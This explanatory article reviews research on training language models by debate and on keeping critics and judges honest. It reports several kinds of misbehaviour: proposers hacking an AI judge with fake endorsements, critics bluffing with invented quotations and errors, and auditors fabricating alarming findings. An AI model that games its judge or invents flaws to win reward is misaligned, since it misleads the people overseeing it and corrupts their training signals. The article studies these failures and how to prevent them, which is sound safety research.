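The debaters were copies of a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. Kenton and colleagues trained on half of the problems and measured accuracy on the other half.

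Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The setup copies how Kenton and colleagues expect AI companies to train models, with each generation judging the training of the next while people write the debate rules and audit the results.

The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge read only the proposer's solution. In debate, the judge also read a critique, limited to 50, 100 or 150 words because the critic dominated the game without a limit. The reward was the average of eight votes on whether the final answer was correct. RLVR was again the upper bound.

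A single model played both roles under different instructions, with about half of each training batch devoted to each role. Both debaters could reason privately before writing, without the tight limit Wells and colleagues had imposed.

### Measuring the judge

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The MCC is calculated from four counts: correct solutions accepted (TP) and rejected (FN), and wrong solutions accepted (FP) and rejected (TN).

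MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The table gives invented verdicts on 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct:

| | Sound judge | Judge hacked by the proposer | Judge hacked by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (TP) | 63 | 69 | 14 |
| Correct solutions rejected (FN) | 7 | 1 | 56 |
| Wrong solutions accepted (FP) | 9 | 27 | 2 |
| Wrong solutions rejected (TN) | 21 | 3 | 28 |
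| Proposer's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 72% | 42% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Judge accuracy looks acceptable in the middle column because a judge that accepts nearly everything is right about most solutions when most of them are correct. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC because it is low in both hacked cases, and they treat a fall in MCC during training as reward hacking.

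MCC also changes slightly when only the proposer's accuracy changes. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, MCC falls from 0.62 to 0.60 as the proposer's accuracy rises from 66% to 75%. The proposer's accuracy varies over roughly that range in these runs, so a large fall in MCC must come from the judge's verdicts.

### A higher peak that lasted

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Accuracy with further training |
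|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% | Fell |
| Debate | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| RLVR | 77.3% | Leveled off |

Debate peaked 2.1 percentage points above RLAIF, and RLVR peaked 4.7 points above RLAIF. Debate therefore recovered about 45% (2.1 / 4.7) of what the developer loses by using the judge instead of an answer key.

That percentage is uncertain because the RLVR figure comes from a single run. If another run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. The RLAIF figure pools three runs that differ only in their random seed, and the debate figure pools four with different word limits or instructions. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although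 attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together.

After the peak, the reward under RLAIF kept climbing while accuracy and MCC declined. Under debate, the reward rose more moderately, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held steady.

A developer with an answer key could stop an RLAIF run at its best point and lose only those two points. Without the key, the developer sees a reward that is still improving and has no reason to stop. Developers therefore could not reliably obtain RLAIF's peak score of 72.6% on the tasks for which they need a judge. A debate run, by contrast, can continue well past its best point and still produce nearly its best model.

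Stable accuracy could hide the cycles that Irving and colleagues worried about, in which debaters keep changing strategy without getting better. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in one training run. Against the same critic, later proposers won more often than earlier ones until about 40% of the way through training. Critics improved against a fixed proposer for roughly the first quarter of training. After those points, neither side improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling.

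### What the unopposed model learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to include commentary in its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic and declared the answer correct. About 90% of solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts, and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

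One published solution concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer noted that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible piles, and assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first.

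But letter 9 could arrive at any point in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. If *k* of the earlier letters remain, these possibilities give *k* + 2 orders. Since *k* averages 3.5 over the 128 piles, the answer is 128 × 5.5 = 704.

After answering 128, the proposer wrote imaginary reviews of its own work. It wrote, "Bob can't find flaws," using the critic's name, and made up a verdict in which the judge called the logic clean. The real judge then repeated the argument step by step and accepted it.

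The instructions may have made this trick easier to find. The proposer's instructions described a critic named Bob who would scrutinize the solution, and the judge's instructions also mentioned him, but no critic took part in RLAIF. With an ordinary RLAIF prompt that mentioned no critic, the proposer might have found a different exploit, but it probably would still have found one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws.

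Over training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its weights never changed, so the proposer had learned to produce text that made the judge check less.

Such tricks also spread easily from one problem to another. With RLVR, the reward was much higher on training problems than on held-out ones, and the gap widened when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems. The gap was much smaller with a judge, but partly because the model had learned how to please the judge, which also raised its reward on held-out problems. A fake endorsement works on any problem, unlike a method for counting piles of letters, which is of little use in geometry. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could have an outsized effect on a model.

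### What changed with a critic

Late in debate training, the proposer still used shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not show the other habits. The judge went carefully through both the solution and the critique.

The critique could make a difference. In one debate, the task was to find the smallest possible product of two sums, x/y + y/z + z/x and y/x + z/y + x/z, where *x*, *y* and *z* are positive and the two sums add up to 8. The proposer showed that the first sum had to be at least 3.62, then assumed it could equal that bound, which gave a product of about 15.86.

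The critic objected that no positive numbers reach the bound, and the judge confirmed this. At the bound the three ratios would have to be equal, and since they always multiply to 1, each would be 1 and they would add up to 3. The judge tried several approaches without finding the true minimum, about 15.97, but it still rejected the wrong answer because the critic had told it what to check.

Not all critiques were this good. The critic often pointed to steps that the proposer really had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled over wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex. These quibbles sometimes won it one or two votes out of eight, but seldom a majority. In another published debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution mishandled a case involving zero, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

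Early in training, the critic frequently conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when its instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" whose duty was to confirm correct work. Critics instructed instead to present the strongest evidence against every solution ended training with the same behavior. The critic therefore became less honest, even though proposer accuracy improved and the judge's verdicts remained reliable.

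Some of debate's stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep two-player training stable, and used only half of each batch to train solutions. In RLAIF, impersonation was nearly universal after 30% of the run. A proposer learning a quarter as fast would need 120% of a run to reach that point, so training would end first.

Two results are evidence against this being the whole explanation. Accuracy under debate leveled off about 40% of the way through the run, when a model that was only learning slowly should still have been improving, and it leveled off above RLAIF's best accuracy. An RLAIF run at the lower learning rate would be a simple control, but the paper does not report one.

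### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The standard judge was slightly better at solving the problems than the untrained proposer, so it could often work out an answer on its own. To make it depend on the debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words.

With this weakened judge, the unopposed proposer learned to hack it very quickly, writing lines such as "The judge is convinced." Two-turn debate achieved higher MCC and accuracy, and both were higher still with a third turn in which the proposer answered the critique. With this rebuttal, accuracy came close to that of two-turn debate under the standard judge. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal had made no difference, presumably because there was little left to improve.

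MCC started lower in the three-turn runs than in two-turn debate with the standard judge, but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline matters more than the level of MCC. This fits the formula for the proposer's advantage, in which a poor judge merely slows learning if it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

The arguments were often dishonest. In two-turn debate, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution, falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, and putting its claims in bold or capitals. When its objections were valid, they nearly always concerned copying mistakes, and the weakened judge was easily swayed either way. The proposer's rebuttals also used bold type and capitals and made accusations against the critic.

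Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. In one debate, the critic named no error but asked the judge to look closely at the proposer's use of a derivative. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge correctly accepted the solution. An invented quotation is probably easier to handle after the proposer has denied it, especially for a judge that can't reason before giving a verdict.

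The third turn also gave the proposer the last word. In Wells and colleagues' longest debates, the critic spoke last, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. A comparison with debates that give the critic a fourth turn would show whether the rebuttal helped because of its content or only because it came last.

### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also started some runs with dishonest debaters. They instructed the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in correct ones. The judge received its usual instructions.

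At first, the proposer followed the instruction to give a wrong answer, but not skillfully. One problem asked for the smallest whole number *n* for which *n* and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different after rounding down. The proposer found no solution in its calculations, then answered 1,024 without explanation. This is wrong because the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2; the correct answer is 4,096. The judge initially identified 1,024 as the known answer to this problem, but it then computed the roots and rejected the solution. Elsewhere, the proposer revealed its instructions with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer."

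Training undid this. The proposer's accuracy rose to about the same peak as under normal instructions, and its solutions became indistinguishable from those of a proposer that had never received the bad instructions. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error.

This is good evidence that lying was the harder strategy for the proposer, at least on problems it could solve. It is weaker evidence for debate, because the proposer also recovered without a critic. As before, MCC and accuracy under the standard judge held up better with the critic than without it. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer learned to ignore its instructions over about the first 20% of training and then began to hack the judge.

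Training did not make the misleading critic honest. Early on, it was vague, missed blatant errors and sometimes conceded to faulty mathematics. Later, it often bluffed and made up arithmetic errors, and the weakened judge believed it. MCC was worse than with a normally instructed critic, but the proposer's accuracy rose by about as much.

Training corrected only one of the two debaters because a critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution. This discourages the critic from following an instruction to defend wrong solutions but encourages it to follow an instruction to invent flaws in correct ones. Only a judge that reliably detected invented flaws could have removed the incentive to invent them, and this judge did not detect them reliably.

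Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild because the dishonesty came from a prompt rather than from earlier training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied exploration hacking in debate and found that performance recovered more slowly on a targeted topic than on others.

### Changes that did not help

Before crediting the critic, Kenton and colleagues tried two simpler ways to make RLAIF harder to hack. In pairwise comparison, the judge chose the better of two solutions, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge spot a wrong one, but the proposer hacked the judge faster than in ordinary RLAIF.

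An inherent weakness of pairing is that the judge must often reward one of two solutions that are both right or both wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, two independent attempts differ in correctness with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. In the remaining cases, the judge can choose only on grounds such as style, and training reinforces its preferences. Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges had also ended in manipulation when the judge compared responses in pairs.

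In the other attempt, the proposer wrote its solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly. Kenton and colleagues guess that the formatting rules took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics.

In preliminary experiments, two variants of debate did no better than RLAIF and sometimes did worse. One permitted draws, and the other used a fixed, untrained model as the critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic together with the proposer is essential.

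This seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, in which a fixed critic helped and optimizing the critic added no measurable benefit. The two results are compatible if a fixed critic helps only until the proposer learns to get past it. Arcadia raised this possibility itself, and its selection may have stopped too early to show it.

Other differences could matter as much. Arcadia Alignment averaged the judge's scores over 50 critiques of each solution. Its judge also usually answered in one word, whereas the Google DeepMind judge reasoned at length, so a critic could probably help it less.

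"Essential" is also a strong word, because the paper reports this finding in only part of one sentence and gives no curves or details of the fixed critic. The result still makes it less likely that developers can skip self-play and prompt a critic instead.

### Why Wells and colleagues got a different result

Wells and colleagues had found that accuracy rose while judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' results mainly to saturation. They argue that, apart from the tight limit on its reasoning, the earlier model had little left to learn as either proposer or critic. In the Google DeepMind runs, the model had to learn both to solve the problems and to critique solutions. Those runs also updated all of the model's weights.

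Saturation could well encourage bluffing. If nearly every solution is correct, an honest critic has almost no real errors to report, and it can earn more reward only by raising false objections. Looking for real errors earns a reward more often when a quarter of the solutions are wrong, as in the debate runs at their peak.

But the two sets of results are more alike than they seem. In both, the critic stopped admitting that solutions were correct, regardless of its instructions. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, their critic bluffed much as the earlier one had. When they removed the 150-word limit on critiques, the critic hacked even the standard judge and accuracy collapsed. The improvement may therefore be due more to the word limit and a judge that reasons than to harder problems, though no experiment has changed these conditions one at a time.

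### The limits of checkable answers

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because an answer key let them detect the hacking. A developer who has an answer key would use RLVR, so debate has to be shown to work on tasks without one, such as open-ended research, summaries of long documents and subjective judgments. In the problem with the two sums, the critic won because the judge could confirm its objection with a few lines of algebra. On tasks without an answer key, the judge has no such calculation to check when both sides sound plausible.

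Grading only the final answer made the judge's job harder in one respect, though. When a critic finds a faulty step in a solution, the answer may still be right, so the judge can't simply reject the solution. It may have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Grading only the answer also meant that neither RLVR nor debate discouraged a proposer from reaching a correct answer by bad reasoning.

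It is also unclear why debate did not match RLVR. The critic may have been the bottleneck, since a critic improved only slowly even when Kenton and colleagues used ground truth to reward it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Sharing weights between the roles may also have hurt the proposer, because learning to attack answers could interfere with learning to solve problems. Separate weights would avoid this but double the memory required, and debate already needed more training steps than RLAIF.

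The main reason Kenton and colleagues give for debate training is to prevent broader misalignment. A coding agent that earns reward by tampering with its tests might learn that cheating is acceptable in general, and a critic that exposed the tampering would remove the reward. They did not test whether debate prevents this broader misalignment. The model, which used the same weights for both roles, stopped impersonating the judge as proposer but learned to bluff as critic.

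The researchers next propose to use tasks without answer keys, with a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of ground truth. That judge would also need to be checked, because the large model used this way in Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning judges was fooled too.

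## Rewards and rules meant to keep the critic honest (2024–2026)

Suppose a proposer has given a correct answer. The judge will accept it with probability 0.9 if the critic concedes, but only 0.6 if the critic makes up a flaw. The critic's reward is one minus that probability, so conceding earns 0.1 and bluffing earns 0.4. Critics learned to bluff both in the MATS project and at Google DeepMind, as we would expect from this incentive.

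Giving the proposer a rebuttal doesn't solve this by itself. If the proposer exposes the bluff, the judge accepts the answer and the critic ends up with about the 0.1 it would have earned by conceding, so trying costs it nothing. Honesty pays only if a failed bluff leaves the critic worse off than a concession. A penalty would have to satisfy:

penalty × chance of catching the bluff > 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

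If someone catches every bluff, a penalty just above 0.3 is enough. If they catch half, it must exceed 0.6. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 3, which is three times the most a critic can win in a debate.

Large penalties can discourage correct objections, because any detector will sometimes punish a critic that is right. Suppose that objecting to a wrong answer raises the critic's reward from 0.2 to 0.7, and that the detector catches half of all bluffs but also penalizes a tenth of true objections. With a penalty of 1, the critic gains by objecting whenever it estimates more than a one-in-three chance that the answer is wrong. With a penalty of 3, that estimate has to reach 86%, so the critic would leave many real errors unchallenged.

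It is also unclear who would detect bluffs. The judge can't do it alone, because a bluff earns reward only if it fools the judge. The proposer has the most information about the solution, but it has an incentive to call every objection false. An answer key would settle most cases, but a developer who had one for every problem would not need debate.

### Word limits and instructions

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward long texts. In the main runs, a critic that exceeded its word limit lost reward in proportion to the excess, a penalty that did not require anyone to detect bluffs.

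Training went much the same way with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reached similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

A word limit reduces the reward for bluffing, but not enough to make conceding the better choice. In the example, it might cut the reward for a bluff from 0.4 to 0.2, which is still more than the 0.1 for conceding. This would explain why critics under a limit still stopped conceding.

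The limit also makes it harder for honest critics to explain some flaws. One sentence is enough to point out a multiplication error, but explaining why a proof misses a case may take a page. In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues worry that the judge may therefore miss subtle flaws. They attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play, since the critic can tailor its attack to a finished solution while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. They partly welcome this advantage because it forces the proposer to write a very convincing solution, but they also think that judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

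In work at Google DeepMind, instructing critics to be honest had no lasting effect. Some critics were told that if they found no error, they could truthfully point the judge to the step that most needed checking, but even they learned to quibble.

For example, suppose the model writes eight critiques of the same correct solution. Seven follow the instructions and concede, and each receives a reward of 0.1. The eighth bluffs and receives 0.4. The average reward is about 0.14, so the bluff has an advantage of +0.26 and each concession has an advantage of −0.04, which means training makes the bluff more likely.

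### Rewarding the critic for the right verdict

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using known answers, while keeping the proposer fixed. In one experiment, the critic earned reward for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well on held-out problems. In another, it earned reward when the judge reached the right verdict. This rule would favor honesty in the example above, giving 0.9 for conceding and 0.6 for bluffing, but the critic's reward rose only slowly in the experiment.

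The model could evidently learn to recognize wrong answers, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. This critic also had a harder task than an ordinary one because it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. If true objections often fail to convince a judge, that may partly explain why ordinary critics exaggerate.

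Rewarding a critic for the right verdict still wouldn't discourage it from inventing flaws in wrong solutions, and computing that reward requires an answer key. A developer could train the critic on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without them, but these experiments did not test that.

*MADA-RL* (2026) uses known answers in a different way. Its critic reads several proposers' answers to a question and then gives its own. The main part of its training signal is:

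2 × (critic's correctness − proposers' average accuracy)

If the critic is right when only a quarter of the proposers are, it gets +1.5. If all the proposers are right, the critic gets nothing for agreeing and −2 for a wrong answer. This removes the incentive to contradict a correct answer while still rewarding corrections. However, the critic doesn't have to persuade a judge, so the method can't show whether the critic would argue honestly.

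In a reply to a comment on their post, Elasky and colleagues describe a rule they plan to use for training debaters. When the debaters disagree, the judge's verdict gives one a positive reward and the other a negative one. When they agree, both get zero reward if their answer is right and a negative reward if it is wrong.

If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a concession 0, bluffing in the example would score 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, which is worse than conceding. Bluffing would beat conceding only if it fooled the judge more than half the time, and nobody would have to identify the bluffs. Someone would still have to identify when the critic had conceded to a wrong answer, because otherwise a critic that doubted it could persuade the judge would concede. The closest published evidence is discouraging, since Kenton and colleagues' preliminary debates with draws did no better than training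 without a critic.

### Penalizing false objections

The MATS researchers suggested a large penalty for critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious. Nobody seems to have tested this in debate training, but DeepSeek tested a similar idea on a model that checks mathematical proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). This verifier had to list the problems in a proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward was one minus the distance between its score and a human expert's. It therefore earned full reward for giving a proof a 0 whenever the expert did, even if every problem it listed was imaginary.

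To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues asked experts to rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to imitate those ratings. It checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward was:

reward = format × accuracy of the score × meta-verifier's rating

The format term is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score based on an invented flaw can receive no reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. This is promising, but the ratings came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to produce whatever the meta-verifier rates highly.

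This kind of penalty might work even for hard problems because checking a specific objection is easier than finding a flaw. Shao and colleagues used this difference to reduce their need for experts. They generated many analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported problem several times. If majority votes confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was confirmed, it received a 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

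Later work has adopted the idea. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies it to a model that checks images. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a meta-verifier to compare a verifier's objections with expert notes on the same proof. Objections to anything after the first fatal error don't count as false, presumably because later steps may depend on that error.

A debate critic would have more incentive than a proof checker to fool a meta-verifier. DeepSeek's verifier was not rewarded for low scores as such, whereas a debate critic gets more reward whenever the judge rejects the answer. The meta-verifier would in effect be a second judge, and training would reward the critic for fooling both.

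The MATS researchers also suggested having the debaters write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic no longer speaks last. Existing debates with simultaneous speeches do not test this remedy. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters that way but assigned each one an answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues had both sides write their rebuttals at the same time, but they did not train the debaters, and the critic was free to agree. Their judge also always read the critic's speech last.

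Simultaneous statements would also allow the back-stabbing that some MATS critics learned. A critic could agree at first and save its objection for the final statement, which the proposer could not answer because it would be writing its own at the same time. To prevent this, the rules would also have to forbid new objections in final statements.

### Objections that a tool can check

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing the judge with an external validator. The critic names one specific likely error in the proposer's output, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input on which a program fails. The validator then checks the objection, for example by looking up the fact in Wikipedia. If the objection holds, the critic gets 1 and the proposer 0; if not, the rewards are reversed. The critic therefore gets nothing for a false objection, however persuasive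 it sounds. But it also gets 0 whatever it writes about a flawless answer, so it has no incentive to concede.

In eight-sentence biographies by an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of facts that were correct rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for Wu and colleagues' method. They also varied the training of a four-billion-parameter model to see which parts mattered:

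| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic with random verdicts in place of the validator's | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Fixed critic with validator | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic with validator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

A reliable validator was essential. The fixed critic appears to do slightly better than the trained one, but only because the proposer learned to state fewer facts.

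The simplest way to keep the critic from learning to bluff is not to train it. Arcadia Alignment suspected that a fixed critic might stop being enough once the proposer had learned to get past it. Wu and colleagues saw this happen on programming problems. Over three rounds, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

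Training the critic had only a small effect on the proposer, which solved 93.3% of the HumanEval programming benchmark with a trained critic and 92.1% with a fixed one. The difference is about two of the 164 problems.

The method works only where a tool can settle the objection. A validator can look up a date or run a test, but it can't determine whether an experiment is well designed. It also doesn't check whether a true objection matters, so a critic can win by finding a trivial mistake in an otherwise excellent answer.

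### Training the judge to resist deception

Developers could also reduce the reward for bluffing by training the judge to recognize it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did something similar at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school math problems with known answers. Their game has no critic, only a proposer, called the prover, and a judge, called the verifier. The prover tries to convince the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier, a much smaller model, scores each solution.

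Training alternates between the two models. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained a new verifier to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained a new prover against it. The prover's reward depended on V, the solution's score minus the average score of other solutions written for the same problem in the same role:

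| Solution | V above 0 | V at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the role (correct if helpful, wrong if sneaky) | +V | −1 |
| Does not suit the role | −V | −1 |

In the helpful role, a wrong solution that scores above average therefore loses more reward the more convincing it is. Giving a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't suit its role worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognize errors.

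Verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested them by training new provers solely to deceive them. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier about a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. A verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable. One as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

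People working under a time limit also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, but that model's solutions became hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax."

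In debate, a developer could similarly train the judge on spurious critiques of solutions known to be correct. If the judge learned to ignore them, the reward for bluffing in the example would fall from 0.4 toward 0.1. In its 2023 debate run, Anthropic stopped the debaters from hacking the judge by training the judge alongside them. The judge would also have to recognize bluffs on problems without known answers, a kind of generalization that Kirchner and colleagues did not test.

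### Auditors that invented findings

An automated auditor is a model that questions another model, the target, to find out whether the target behaves in unwanted ways. It has much the same incentive as a debate critic. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors at Anthropic and first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own. One measured how concerning the target's behavior appeared. The other was a pass-or-fail reward, used with targets whose instructions contained a hidden behavior for the auditor to find.

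Auditors hacked both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions they had not established. Auditors trained on the first reward often pressured the target into a confession, while those trained on the second became aggressive and manipulative.

Two changes fixed most of this. A judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, and half the targets in each training batch had nothing planted in them. Rosu and Wang found that these harmless targets were necessary to keep false alarms rare. With both changes, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It came to run controlled experiments, varying the scenario to see how the target responded, and did not push for a confession.

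Comparing outputs in pairs doesn't always help. When Kenton and colleagues had their judge compare two mathematics solutions, the proposer hacked the judge faster than before. The auditors may have done better because the researchers had planted the behaviors, so each investigation had a right answer.

A developer could also use harmless cases in debate by mixing in some solutions known to be correct and penalizing the critic for objecting to them. If these made up a tenth of the correct solutions and the critic couldn't tell which they were, the chance of catching a bluff would be one in ten, so the penalty would have to exceed 3. With a penalty of 4, the critic in the earlier example would still gain by objecting whenever it was more than about 17% sure of an error, because true objections would never be penalized. No one seems to have tried this in a debate experiment. It would fail if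 the critic learned to recognize the test cases, which might happen if problems with known answers tend to be easier.

### Does the bluffing stay in the critic's role?

All these remedies have drawbacks, and a developer who would deploy only the proposer's first answer might decide that an honest critic isn't worth them. Kenton and colleagues accept a lying critic for this reason, but they were not satisfied with theirs. It pointed out real mistakes, but it also insisted that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

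They also mention that the critic's honesty would matter directly if a developer sometimes ran the full debate after deployment to catch a model misbehaving. A critic that attacked everything would raise so many false alarms that people might learn to ignore it.

The main argument against tolerating a dishonest critic is that it shares its weights with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues worry that rewarded cheating may spread to other behavior, and that concern applies equally to a model rewarded for inventing quotations and errors. Discarding the critic's text after training doesn't remove what the model learned from writing it.

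No published experiment has directly measured whether bluffing spreads from the critic's role to ordinary use, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Kirchner and colleagues found that the helpful prover became less accurate toward the end of each round, and suggested that sharing weights with the sneaky prover may be the cause. If so, training in one role can affect another, though the effect they found was on accuracy, not honesty. In Kenton and colleagues' main debate runs, the proposer did not start impersonating the judge while the critic was learning to quibble, so a model can behave differently in the two roles, at least when each has its own reward.

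DeepSeek's work suggests that training a model to verify proofs doesn't automatically make it review its own proofs honestly. Shao and colleagues started their proof writer from the trained verifier, yet when it was asked to write a proof and then review it, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They had to reward honest self-review as well, so the quality of the proof counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the review for 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof could receive 0.24 for rating it as worthless and describing its flaws accurately, but nothing for rating it as perfect.

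Researchers could test for transfer by counting the false objections a model makes when reviewing correct work outside a debate, before and after debate training. Repeating the test on a proposer trained with a separate critic would show whether shared weights caused any increase. Wu and colleagues used separate models for the two roles, so training the critic did not change the proposer's weights.
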